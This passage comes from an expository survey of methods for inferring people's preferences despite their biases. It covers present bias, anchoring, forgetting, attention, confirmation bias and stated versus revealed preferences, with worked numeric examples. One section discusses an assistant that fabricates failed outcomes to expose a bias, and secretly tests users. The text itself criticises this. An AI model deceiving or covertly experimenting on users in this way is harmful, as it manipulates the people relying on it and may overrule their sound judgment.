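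Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used this idea to interpret walks through a small simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives the walker some value on arrival and some more one step later. Walkers may have present bias, either naive or sophisticated. Those who do divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. Walkers may also be wrong about which places are open, and they correct their beliefs as they go.

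The algorithm evaluates many combinations of five unknowns: the reward function, the walker's initial beliefs, the kind of discounting (none, naive or sophisticated), k, and the amount of noise. It starts with equal probabilities within fixed limits, calculates how likely each combination makes the observed walk, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

One walker sets out on the shortest route to the café but turns into a donut store on the way. Someone who had wanted donuts from the start would have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer, so the algorithm infers that the walker is either very noisy or naive. If the walker is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, since they headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. A second walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut store. This could be a sophisticated person avoiding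 temptation, a noisy one, or someone who wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. One walk isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the algorithm assigns a probability to each.

In a third test, the walker eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. The algorithm gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café. Without present bias in the model, the algorithm infers that the walker prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

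To check whether such conclusions were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a majority. Another 120 people had seen earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and knew that the walker was well informed. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People who had no such background and wrote their own explanations mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more than temptation, and the algorithm's top three explanations were the same as theirs.

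Agreement with human judges shows that the algorithm makes the same assumptions about people that the judges do, and those assumptions can be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard of comparison is a priority. The method also depends on having the right family of biases. Misjudging distances is not in the family, so if a walker takes the long way round for that reason, the algorithm has to attribute the detour to noise, taste, a false belief about what is open, or self-control.

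### Learning from rejected advice

An assistant may have to help with a task that it has never seen the person do. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant for this case that infers both the reward function and the bias while it is helping. It makes suggestions, and the person decides whether to follow them. In their model, the person first picks an action by a Boltzmann rule, then compares it with the suggestion and switches with probability

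P(switch) = logistic(β₂ × (Q(suggestion) − Q(own choice)))

Here β₂ is the rationality parameter for this second, easier choice. The Q-values come from the person's own view of the problem, which may be distorted. A rejected suggestion can therefore indicate either dislike or bias.

In one of their tasks, simulated people plan a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half of them have an anchoring bias, which makes them reject any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant suggests a museum 600 metres away, which would be worth either 2 more or 2 less to the person than their own choice. With β₂ = 1, someone without the bias rejects the museum 12% of the time if they would like it and 88% of the time if they wouldn't. After a rejection, an assistant that rules out anchoring multiplies the odds that the person dislikes the museum by 7.4. An assistant that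 gives anchoring an even chance multiplies them by only 1.7, because an anchored person would have rejected the museum either way. Once the person has accepted similar museums nearby and rejected several distant ones, the bias becomes the better explanation.

De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with one that assumed everyone was anchored and one that assumed nobody was. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred the bias was helping people plan significantly better trips than the other two.

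Their second task is managing stocks of three products over 50 periods. The simulated manager is too optimistic or pessimistic about demand, and plans as if demand is always a certain number of standard deviations above or below its average. The table gives the average total reward over 20 runs.

| Who makes the decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant, after watching the manager for 10 periods | 165.6 |
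| Assistant, handing control back when it is unsure | 163.1 |
| Manager or assistant, with the assistant choosing whether to advise or act | 175.0 |
| Manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant that already knows the reward function | 187.6 |

The assistant that gave advice did almost as well as one that knew exactly what the manager wanted. Inferring the bias may not explain the whole gain, because the assistants in the second and third rows inferred it too. De Peuter and Kaski think that much of the advantage of advice comes from the person being able to ignore bad suggestions. However, in a separate comparison, advice-giving assistants that made the same assumption about every manager, whether optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased, all did significantly worse than the one that inferred the bias.

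This method assumes a model of how people respond to advice instead of assuming a fixed bias. The simulated people followed that model exactly, and De Peuter and Kaski say they did not test what happens when the model is wrong. They also point out that the freedom to reject advice protects people only if they are likely to reject bad advice. An optimistic manager, for example, might gladly accept a suggestion to produce too much.

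### Tracking what a person has forgotten

Some errors depend on a person's state of mind at the time. Someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone may search several unlikely places for it. To help, an assistant would have to know both how forgetful the person is in general and what they have forgotten now.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies this problem in a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in a hallway, can look at an object in a room at the bottom, and then has to go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object disappears from memory with probability θ. The person makes the best decisions that their memory allows. With θ = 0, they look once and walk straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they stay to look several times, and with θ = 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back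 to check. With θ = 1, looking is pointless, so they guess.

The assistant sees everything the person sees and does, but it can't see their memory. To infer both θ and the current memory, it uses a *nested particle filter*, which keeps two layers of weighted guesses. The outer layer holds candidate values of θ, and each candidate has its own inner layer of imagined memories. After each action, the filter goes through five steps:

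1. It adds the latest observation to every imagined memory and deletes sightings at random, at the rate given by that memory's candidate θ.
2. It works out what a person with each memory would believe about the object.
3. It looks up how likely a person with that belief and that θ would be to take the action the assistant has just seen. Zhu and colleagues compute these probabilities in advance.
4. It multiplies the weight of each imagined memory by this probability.
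5. It multiplies the weight of each candidate θ by the average probability across its imagined memories, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the only two candidates are 0.2 and 0.7, which start out equally likely and have ten imagined memories each. The person sees a ball, takes one step away and then turns back. By then, two of the ten memories have lost the ball under the first candidate, and seven of the ten under the second. If someone who remembers the ball turns back 10% of the time and someone who has forgotten it turns back 90% of the time, the average probability of turning back is 26% under the first candidate and 66% under the second. The probability of 0.7 therefore rises from 50% to 72%. The same weights give an 88% chance that the person has now forgotten the ball, and the assistant needs this estimate to decide whether to say anything.

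Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated people with 11 values of θ between 0 and 1. The average error in the estimate had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. The filter took longer to distinguish values that lead to similar behaviour, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

They then let the assistant do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the person what they had seen, or take a larger penalty to tell them which way to go. It learned to leave people alone if θ was 0.3 or less, and to give more help, including reminders, if θ was between 0.4 and 0.8. The most forgetful people would have forgotten a reminder immediately, so it gave them directions instead.

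In these tests, the assistant is told what the person wants, how the maze works and what form the forgetting takes. The method infers a bias from a known preference, which is only half of the problem that Ann and Ben pose. If a real person went back out of caution or because they enjoyed looking at the object, the filter would classify them as forgetful and the assistant would give them reminders they didn't need. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour.

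### Inferring what a driver overlooks

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) also assumes the reward function is known, and infers which things a person tends not to notice. Its simulated driver first selects some of the objects on the road, then drives as well as possible as if the others did not exist. The driver is more likely to select a set of objects that leads to a good plan, and less likely to select a large set. A bias weight for each type of object makes the driver more or less likely to notice objects of that type. To estimate the weights, the method adds up the probability of the observed driving over every set of objects the driver might have noticed.

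Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did worse for parked cars. A driver loses 10 units of reward for hitting a cone but 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip, so even drivers with a bias against noticing parked cars usually notice them. A bias can therefore be hard to measure because the danger leads people to compensate for it. A tired or distracted driver might stop compensating, and the assistant would have had little warning.

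They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a reward for driving on ice, change the discount factor and increase the noise. Even its best explanation was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the inferred driver mostly kept to the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So a wrong model of the person sometimes makes visibly bad predictions, unlike in the lunch example, where the wrong value of b fitted perfectly.

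In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, with 215 simulated drivers. Twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover biases in which other vehicles the driver noticed. The method has not been tested on human drivers, and it assumes that attention stays fixed from the start of each trip. It also requires the reward function to be known. If a driver crossed the ice because they enjoyed sliding, the method would infer that they hadn't seen it.

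### Learning the whole planner

All the methods so far need a researcher to think of the bias first. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network receives a map and a reward function, and outputs the probability of each move. If the rewards are known, the algorithm adjusts the network until its moves match the person's. If the network is already trained, the algorithm keeps it fixed and adjusts the rewards instead.

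Shah and colleagues used these two operations to build two algorithms. Both assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

*Algorithm 1* also assumes the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then uses the network to infer the rewards in another 1,000.

*Algorithm 2* is given none of the rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated agents that plan perfectly, and uses it to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better.

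The researchers tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. Each simulated person navigated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The table shows the share of the maximum reward earned by the best plan for the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal person | Boltzmann person | Naive present bias with noise |
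|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, nearly optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 47.7% |

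Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But the network only approximates good planning, and for the optimal person, every network did clearly worse than the exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that assistants will need something between learning everything and assuming a specific bias.

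That conclusion looks too pessimistic given the other columns. The exact planner did very badly with the Boltzmann person, and its average over all 12 simulated people is well below that of both learning algorithms. But half of those people were noisy, and the exact planner had the wrong model of them. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner with the right amount of noise.

The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, the algorithm scored the same 2.6% for every kind of person, despite its accurate predictions.

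The near-optimal assumption can also hurt when it fits poorly. With the noisy, naive person, Algorithm 2 did slightly worse than assuming Boltzmann noise, while Algorithm 1 reached 98.5%. But Algorithm 1 needs tasks in which someone already knows what the person wants. A researcher could ask volunteers to collect points in a game, but would then have to assume that the volunteers cared only about the points and made the same kinds of errors elsewhere. Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on task-specific rules of thumb.

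Rohin Shah later became less optimistic about inferring everything a person values and then optimising for it. He would rather build systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning while they act on it. He still thought the work showed that a suitable starting assumption makes reward inference more robust to biases, but he expected giving the algorithm more information to work better in practice.

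### Does predicting choices reveal preferences?

A model of a person can also allow for habits and quirks without naming any bias. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution does this by giving probabilities to whole policies instead of single actions. In their example, a commuter drives route A every day although route B is shorter. In a very simple version, the assistant starts with a 27% chance that the commuter always takes A and a 73% chance that they always take B. After the first morning on route A, it expects route A from then on, which the ordinary Boltzmann model would never do. This improves the prediction, but only because the assistant already knew that the commuter wanted the shorter route. Without that knowledge, four mornings on route A could just as well mean that the commuter likes the scenery.

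*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on data from people playing games. In one game, 52 participants crossed a busy street, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The researchers assumed that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance depends on the situation.

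Their method has two stages. The first learns one reward function and several planners that all pursue it but look different distances ahead. On the highway, each planner counts rewards step by step over the next 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, depending on the planner, and uses a rough estimate of the value of everything after that. The algorithm trains the planners on the current reward function, then adjusts the function to better distinguish the planners' moves from the participants' moves. Repeating this makes the planners more and more like the participants. The second stage freezes the planners and trains another network to choose how much weight to give each one in each situation.

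The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's action in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited distance for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Distance varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Distance varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
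| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Assuming that people have limited foresight clearly improves predictions, and letting that foresight vary with the situation improves them more. But direct imitation, which learns a policy without modeling what anyone wants, predicted best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicted equally well. An assistant using either model could anticipate the person's next move but, as Christiano argued, would have no basis for doing better than the person.

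Although the new method made better predictions, it inferred preferences surprisingly similar to those from the standard method. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 for street crossing and 0.86 for the highway. These correlations were only slightly lower than those between two training runs of the new method, which were about 0.80 and 0.87. The inferred rewards may not depend much on the assumed planner, or both methods may share the same error, and nobody can check the rewards against what the participants cared about.

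The method at least avoided copying all of the behaviour into the reward function. The inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten types of street-crossing situation the researchers examined, even though participants stood still more often in six of them. A pedestrian who wants to cross may well wait for a car to pass, so it makes sense for the planner to account for this difference.

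It is less clear whether the inferred foresight describes a real trait. Participants who scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire had less variable foresight, with a correlation of −0.30. This weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how well people did in the game. On the highway, more impulsive participants shifted further towards long foresight near other vehicles. In the street-crossing game, the shift went the other way and was not significant. The highway measure also varied a lot between training runs. Kim and colleagues call the inferred distance a proxy and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure. The method will attribute people's hesitation to how far they look ahead even if the cause is something else, such as distraction.

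Predicting behavior therefore reveals preferences only to the extent that competing explanations lead to different predictions. Sometimes they do, as with Banerjee and colleagues' driver, because no reward for ice could reproduce the driving of someone who hadn't seen it. But Ann's and Ben's ordinary lunches don't distinguish between the explanations, however flexible the model is.

### People whose errors change as they learn

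The methods above treat the person's way of making mistakes as fixed, but people often learn what they like by trying things. Someone new to a film service may watch many genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices when only the person sees how rewarding each one was. The observer assumes that the person improves, rather than assuming a fixed bias, and the paper considers two versions of that assumption.

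In the first version, the person is a *no-regret learner*. Their total loss, compared with always making the best choice, grows more slowly than the number of choices, so their average loss per choice falls towards zero. The observer can then simply guess that the person's latest choice is the best option. Acting on these guesses loses at most one unit more in total than the person lost while learning, because the observer has nothing to copy only in the first round. If the person faces several situations, the observer copies the latest choice in each, and the extra loss is at most one unit per situation.

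The observer can't expect to learn much more than which option is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inferring the values of all the options, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. Once the film viewer watches only thrillers, their choices no longer show whether they would prefer a comedy or a documentary. An assistant would need to know this if the service ran out of thrillers.

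In the second version, the person follows the Boltzmann rule using their current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time. The person keeps making occasional mistakes, and these reveal how the other options compare. The observer calculates how often the person has chosen each option over the whole history, then inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for the observer's estimates. The observer has to know β and the sum of all the rewards. The sum fixes the rewards' overall level, much as the economists' anchor action does.

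Suppose Cara, who underrates the salad, discovers its true benefit after 100 lunches and from then on eats cake at only 1.8% of her lunches. An observer who knows the salad's true benefit and averages over her whole history will estimate the value of cake as follows.

| Lunches observed | Cara's overall share of cake | Estimated value of cake (true value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.1% | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 7.7 |
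| 10,000 | 2.5% | 6.3 |

Her early mistakes fade from the average, although slowly, whereas the error from assuming the wrong fixed bias never does.

The assumption that people learn fails for Ben. He already knows what the salad is worth, so he keeps losing the same amount per lunch however long the observer watches. The averaging method will keep estimating the value of his cake at 11. An observer who copies his latest choice will usually suggest cake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first guarantee doesn't help, because it limits the observer's loss only relative to Ben's. Even a person without Ben's bias may learn slowly if the consequences of a choice are hard to observe. The model assumes that people learn the full reward of each choice before they make the next one, but the benefits of eating salad may take years to appear.

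## Can questions and tests reveal the bias?

An assistant can sometimes tell a bias from a preference by asking a question or changing the situation. This is easy with Ann and Ben, who both eat cake at 73.1% of their lunches, because the assistant only has to ask them to order earlier.

### Ordering a week ahead

Ordering a week ahead has the same effect as ordering the evening before. Present bias reduces both the pleasure of the cake and the benefit of the salad, so Ann still chooses cake 73.1% of the time, but Ben only 11.9%. An assistant that has narrowed the possibilities to these two explanations needs very few orders to decide, because each advance order of salad is 3.3 times as likely from Ben as from Ann. Five in a row give odds of about 380 to 1 for Ben.

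The answer is less exact if b could take any value. Ben's choices at the table show that u − 10b = 1, and his advance orders show that b(u − 10) = −2. These equations have two solutions, u = 6 with b = 0.5 and u = 5 with b = 0.4. Salad is the better lunch for him either way, so the assistant can order it. But it couldn't tell whether Ben would gain by swapping his cake for a pastry worth 5.5.

The test also relies on present bias being the only possible error. Cara, who underrates the salad but has no present bias, orders cake 73.1% of the time both at the table and a week ahead, as Ann does. The assistant would conclude that she loves cake and serve it to her, at a loss of 4 per lunch.

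### Biased, or just in a different mood?

Someone with no present bias can also look like Ben. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack when ordering a week ahead, but only about 20% chose one when they got a surprise chance to revise the order. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with consistent preferences could produce the same figures.

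In their example, people feel gorged on one day in five, and the healthy snack is then worth 5 more to them than the unhealthy one. On other days, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. Someone who can't foresee how they will feel should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one is worth 0.2 less on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If 38% of people can't foresee this and the other 62% can, about half of everyone orders the healthy snack in advance, but only a fifth want it on the day. If an assistant mistook this change for weakness and held the 38% to their orders, each of them would be worse off by an average of 0.8 per snack than if they had decided on the day.

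Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem extends to any choice between two options, and to any choice along a scale on which people have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. In these cases, if the researcher sees someone's full advance ranking, the data can rule out consistent preferences only if, for some pair of options, the person's later ranking always reverses the advance one. They know of no experiment of this kind in which that happened. Ben wouldn't meet the standard either, since he still picks salad at about a quarter of his lunches.

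Measuring the strength of the bias is just as hard. In another of their examples, a person plans to split a task equally between two days, but on average does only 45% of it on the first day. Depending on what the person learns between planning and working, and how steeply the cost of effort rises, the same data imply a present-bias factor anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17. (A factor above 1 means giving the future too much weight.) The journal version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), emphasises "pricing out" the options as a way around this. The person says what each option is worth in terms of something whose value to them doesn't change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future.

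### Which of the two choices should the assistant respect?

Even if Ben does have present bias, someone has to decide whether the assistant should follow his advance orders or his choices at the table. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, compared these two kinds of choice among 389 customers of two grocery shops in Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers chose a basket of food from a list of 20 items for delivery a week later. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly let them swap up to four items, and 46% swapped at least one. The new baskets contained less fruit and vegetables and more calories. Statistical tests rejected the idea that the swaps were random noise around stable preferences, although changes of appetite that people couldn't foresee might still explain them.

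Economists usually favor the advance choice, a habit that Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition". They estimated how much people valued different characteristics of food, first from the advance choices and then from the choices at the door. Making everyone keep the advance order would leave about 15% of people worse off according to the values estimated from advance choices, but about 30% according to those estimated from choices at the door.

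An assistant could instead ask people whether they want it to hold them to their orders. When Sadoff and colleagues offered this, 53% of people accepted. Those who had swapped items earlier, whom the offer was meant to help, accepted less often (44%) than those who hadn't (60%). *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Zeidler, 2024) found something similar in a college canteen, where the people who declined to commit were the present-biased ones. In the same study, inconsistency about food was unrelated to inconsistency about money, so an assistant can't use Ben's choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow to measure his present bias about lunch.

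### A bias that watching can't reveal

Ann and Ben differ in how they weigh delays. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) instead study people whose bias distorts how they experience the results of their choices. Each person faces a *multi-armed bandit*, a task in which they repeatedly choose among several options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the person doesn't know.

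After each choice, the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then make the next choice by *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a success rate for each option at random from their current beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. People who do this try many options at first and settle on the good ones later. The assistant sees the person's choices but not their outcomes.

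The simpler of the two biases in the paper is *static*. A success registers with the person as a success with probability g, and a failure registers as a success with probability f. If an option's true success rate is μ, the person experiences a rate of

ν = gμ + f(1 − μ)

Suppose someone with g = 0.75 and f = 0.15 is trying out four restaurants:

| Restaurant | Meals that are good (μ) | Meals that seem good (ν) |
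|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 51% |
| D | 35% | 36% |

An unbiased person might live in another town, where the four restaurants really do serve good meals 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. If both people start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. Their experiences at each restaurant then have the same probabilities, and so do their updated beliefs and next choices. Biechy and colleagues repeat this argument to prove that the two people's choices follow the same distribution however long the assistant watches. If the assistant started with a 50% belief that the person was biased, it will still have that belief after a thousand meals. In simulations, standard classifiers and even the best possible decision rule were right 50% of the time.

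This result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which allowed any planner. Here the assistant knows exactly how the person learns and chooses but still can't detect the bias. An assistant that could see how good the meals were would not have this problem.

Failing to detect the bias isn't always harmful. In the table, the person still ranks the restaurants correctly, as happens whenever g is larger than f, so an assistant that assumed no bias would recommend restaurant C, the best one. But with g = 0.3 and f = 0.8, values that Biechy and colleagues also simulated, the person would think A was the best and C the worst, so the assistant would learn to book A, which is actually the worst.

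### The confirmation trap

With the second bias, the more confident a person is that an option is good, the less likely they are to recognize its failures. In one version, someone who expects an option to succeed 90% of the time recognizes only 1% of its failures, while someone who expects it to succeed 50% of the time recognizes 25%.

Each time a person with this bias experiences a failure as a success, they become more confident, and so less likely to notice the next failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that if such a person isn't too optimistic about the alternatives at the start, there is some chance they will choose an inferior option forever. An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would keep learning, and their mistakes would become rarer.

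In one simulation, the four options had success rates of 50%, 80%, 60% and 30%, and people began with a favourable view of the first. Of 4,000 simulated people with the bias, 1,824 became locked into that option. By round 1,000, the biased group had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased group. An assistant that treated their loyalty as a preference would help keep them locked in. It is still unknown whether an assistant could detect this second bias by watching alone.

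### Making an option fail on purpose

Biechy and colleagues prove that an assistant can expose the second bias by intervening. The assistant makes the person choose one option several times in a row, arranges for it to fail every time, and then lets the person choose freely. An unbiased person will have lost faith in the option, while a biased one will pick it again.

For example, suppose someone starts with a belief about a restaurant equivalent to having eaten five good meals and one bad one there, so they expect a good meal 83% of the time. After 16 forced bad meals, an unbiased person counts 5 good meals out of 22 and expects a good meal 23% of the time. A person who experienced all 16 as good counts 21 out of 22 and expects one 95% of the time.

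In a milder version, the assistant never forces a choice but makes the option fail whenever the person picks it. An unbiased person soon stops picking it and so stops experiencing the failures, while a biased person keeps picking it. The table shows how long each version took in simulation to classify people with 95% accuracy, starting from the beliefs in the example above. The first column follows from the paper's formula for the bias.

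| Forced failures a biased person notices at first | Version | Rounds needed | Failures for an unbiased person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | Forced choices | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 1 in 3,600 | Free choices | 27.0 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 12 | Forced choices | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 in 12 | Free choices | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 9 | Forced choices | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 1 in 9 | Free choices | Not reached in 600 | Not reached |

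The results are best for people who almost never notice failure. The milder version stops working for people who notice one failure in nine, which is still a severe bias. As the bias weakens, the two kinds of people behave more alike, and even the forced version eventually fails.

Forced failures can also be useless for detecting the static bias. If f = 0, the person misses some successes but registers every failure correctly, so a run of forced failures looks the same to them as to an unbiased person. Forced successes might work better, since a biased person would miss some of them, but the paper analyses only failures. If f is above 0, forced failures affect biased and unbiased people differently, but nobody has worked out how well this would distinguish them.

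The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the assistant. Given only people's choices, it did no better than chance. When the input also showed which failures were deliberate, it classified up to 68% of people correctly with forced choices and 55% with free ones. Its confidence scores were more informative than its classifications. At best, a randomly chosen biased person got a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time. The model seems to have detected signs of the bias but used a poorly placed cutoff to classify people.

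### What such a test costs the person

All of these subjects were simulated. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, who might lose trust or leave. The test would also give misleading results if people persisted with a failing option out of habit or because their goals had changed, or dropped one out of annoyance.

Even a test that is right 95% of the time would mislabel many people if the bias were uncommon. Suppose one user in ten has the bias, and the test is equally accurate for people with and without it. The test would correctly flag 9.5% of all users and wrongly flag another 4.5%, so nearly a third of the people it flagged would not have the bias. They would have sat through the failures, and the assistant might then overrule their sound judgment.

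Deception is a more basic problem. The proof relies on failures the assistant causes, but Biechy and colleagues argue that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited outside the theory. They recommend testing only people who have consented, when little is at stake, and with evidence the person can check. But consent may weaken the test, because someone who knows the assistant is faking some failures has good reason to ignore them. An unbiased person would then keep choosing the option, just as a biased one does.

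Asking someone to order a week ahead involves no false outcomes, and they get something they chose, but it still raises ethical questions. Sadoff and colleagues didn't tell the grocery customers that they were in an experiment, because people who know may choose differently. If an assistant kept its tests secret for the same reason, it would be experimenting on someone who relies on it.

### Telling an assistant or showing it

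The least intrusive approach is to ask people what they want. Their answers can be wrong even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people named urgency as the main reason they wanted AI help with an email, although urgency did not predict when they wanted it. The paper suggests that people named urgency because urgent emails are stressful and so easier to remember, and because wanting to save effort sounds less professional.

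In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) directly compared people's instructions with their choices. They analysed the decisions of 267 US adults, who first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. With real money at stake, the participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and finally made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices from their first 13, and another predicted them from the written instructions alone.

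| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The agent that saw participants' choices did better than the one that read their written instructions for 46% of participants and equally well for 27%, so about three quarters conveyed their preferences at least as well by choosing as by writing. As few as two well-selected choices matched the written instructions. Instructions written by Claude did nearly as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be how people describe their preferences, not written instructions in general. The differences are small, however, and most of the accuracy came from guesses the agent could make about anyone.

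Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. They had to pick one of two agents to act for them, and 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But excluding ties, only 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not significantly different from chance. Letting users choose how to instruct an assistant therefore won't reliably give them the better method.

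### Does a high match mean the agent copied the mistakes?

Ellis and Huang score an agent by how often it agrees with the participant's own choices. An assistant would therefore score higher by copying Ben's bias. Serving him cake every day matches 73.1% of his choices at the table, while serving salad matches 26.9%, although salad is worth 4 more to him. If Ben wrote "order me the salad", his instructions would score badly because they left out his bias.

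Something similar could have happened with the lotteries. Some questions tested for patterns like the Allais paradox. For instance, a person might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because the second pair is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points for written instructions, but only 2.6 points for choices.

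Ellis and Huang suggest that these participants have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. It's also possible that their instructions described what they wanted and their choices included mistakes. Agreement with later choices can't show which explanation is right. Copying such patterns seems not to have mattered much overall, because a standard expected-utility model with random errors predicted 75% of the choices, even though it can represent the Allais patterns only as noise. But that model would still treat a consistent error, such as too much caution, as part of what the person wants. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ, as they can under present bias.

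Showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them reconsider might be a better check. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider whenever a choice broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised the choice to fit the rule. An agent trained to match the original choices would have reproduced decisions that these people wanted to take back. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) uses a similar procedure to measure people's attitudes to risk.

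Asking people to reconsider their choices isn't a neutral test either. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that existing versions of this test all involve some "education" or "preaching". People may revise a choice because they see a mistake, or because the experimenter has implied that there is one. Someone who hears the argument for a rule and still keeps a choice that violates it may have a preference the rule doesn't account for.

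### Choosing which question to ask

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so an assistant should ask the most informative ones. A common approach is to choose the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the assistant expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Information gain is measured in bits, and learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true provides one bit. In the table, the assistant thinks a person is equally likely to be like Ann or Ben. It also knows that the tart, a dessert, is worth 8 to any of the three people.

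| Question | Ann chooses cake | Ben chooses cake | Cara chooses cake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake or salad now? | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 bits |
| Cake or salad next week? | 73.1% | 11.9% | 73.1% | 0.30 bits |
| Cake or tart now? | 95.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.60 bits |

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use information gain when a person's demonstrations have left out part of what they want. In one task, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but giving little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that assumed the person was equally careful about both would infer that distance from people hardly matters, and would waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

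Their robot first uses an existing method to sort the features of the task into three groups, and then adjusts its beliefs about each:

- For features that the person taught well, such as distance from the laptop, it keeps what it learned.
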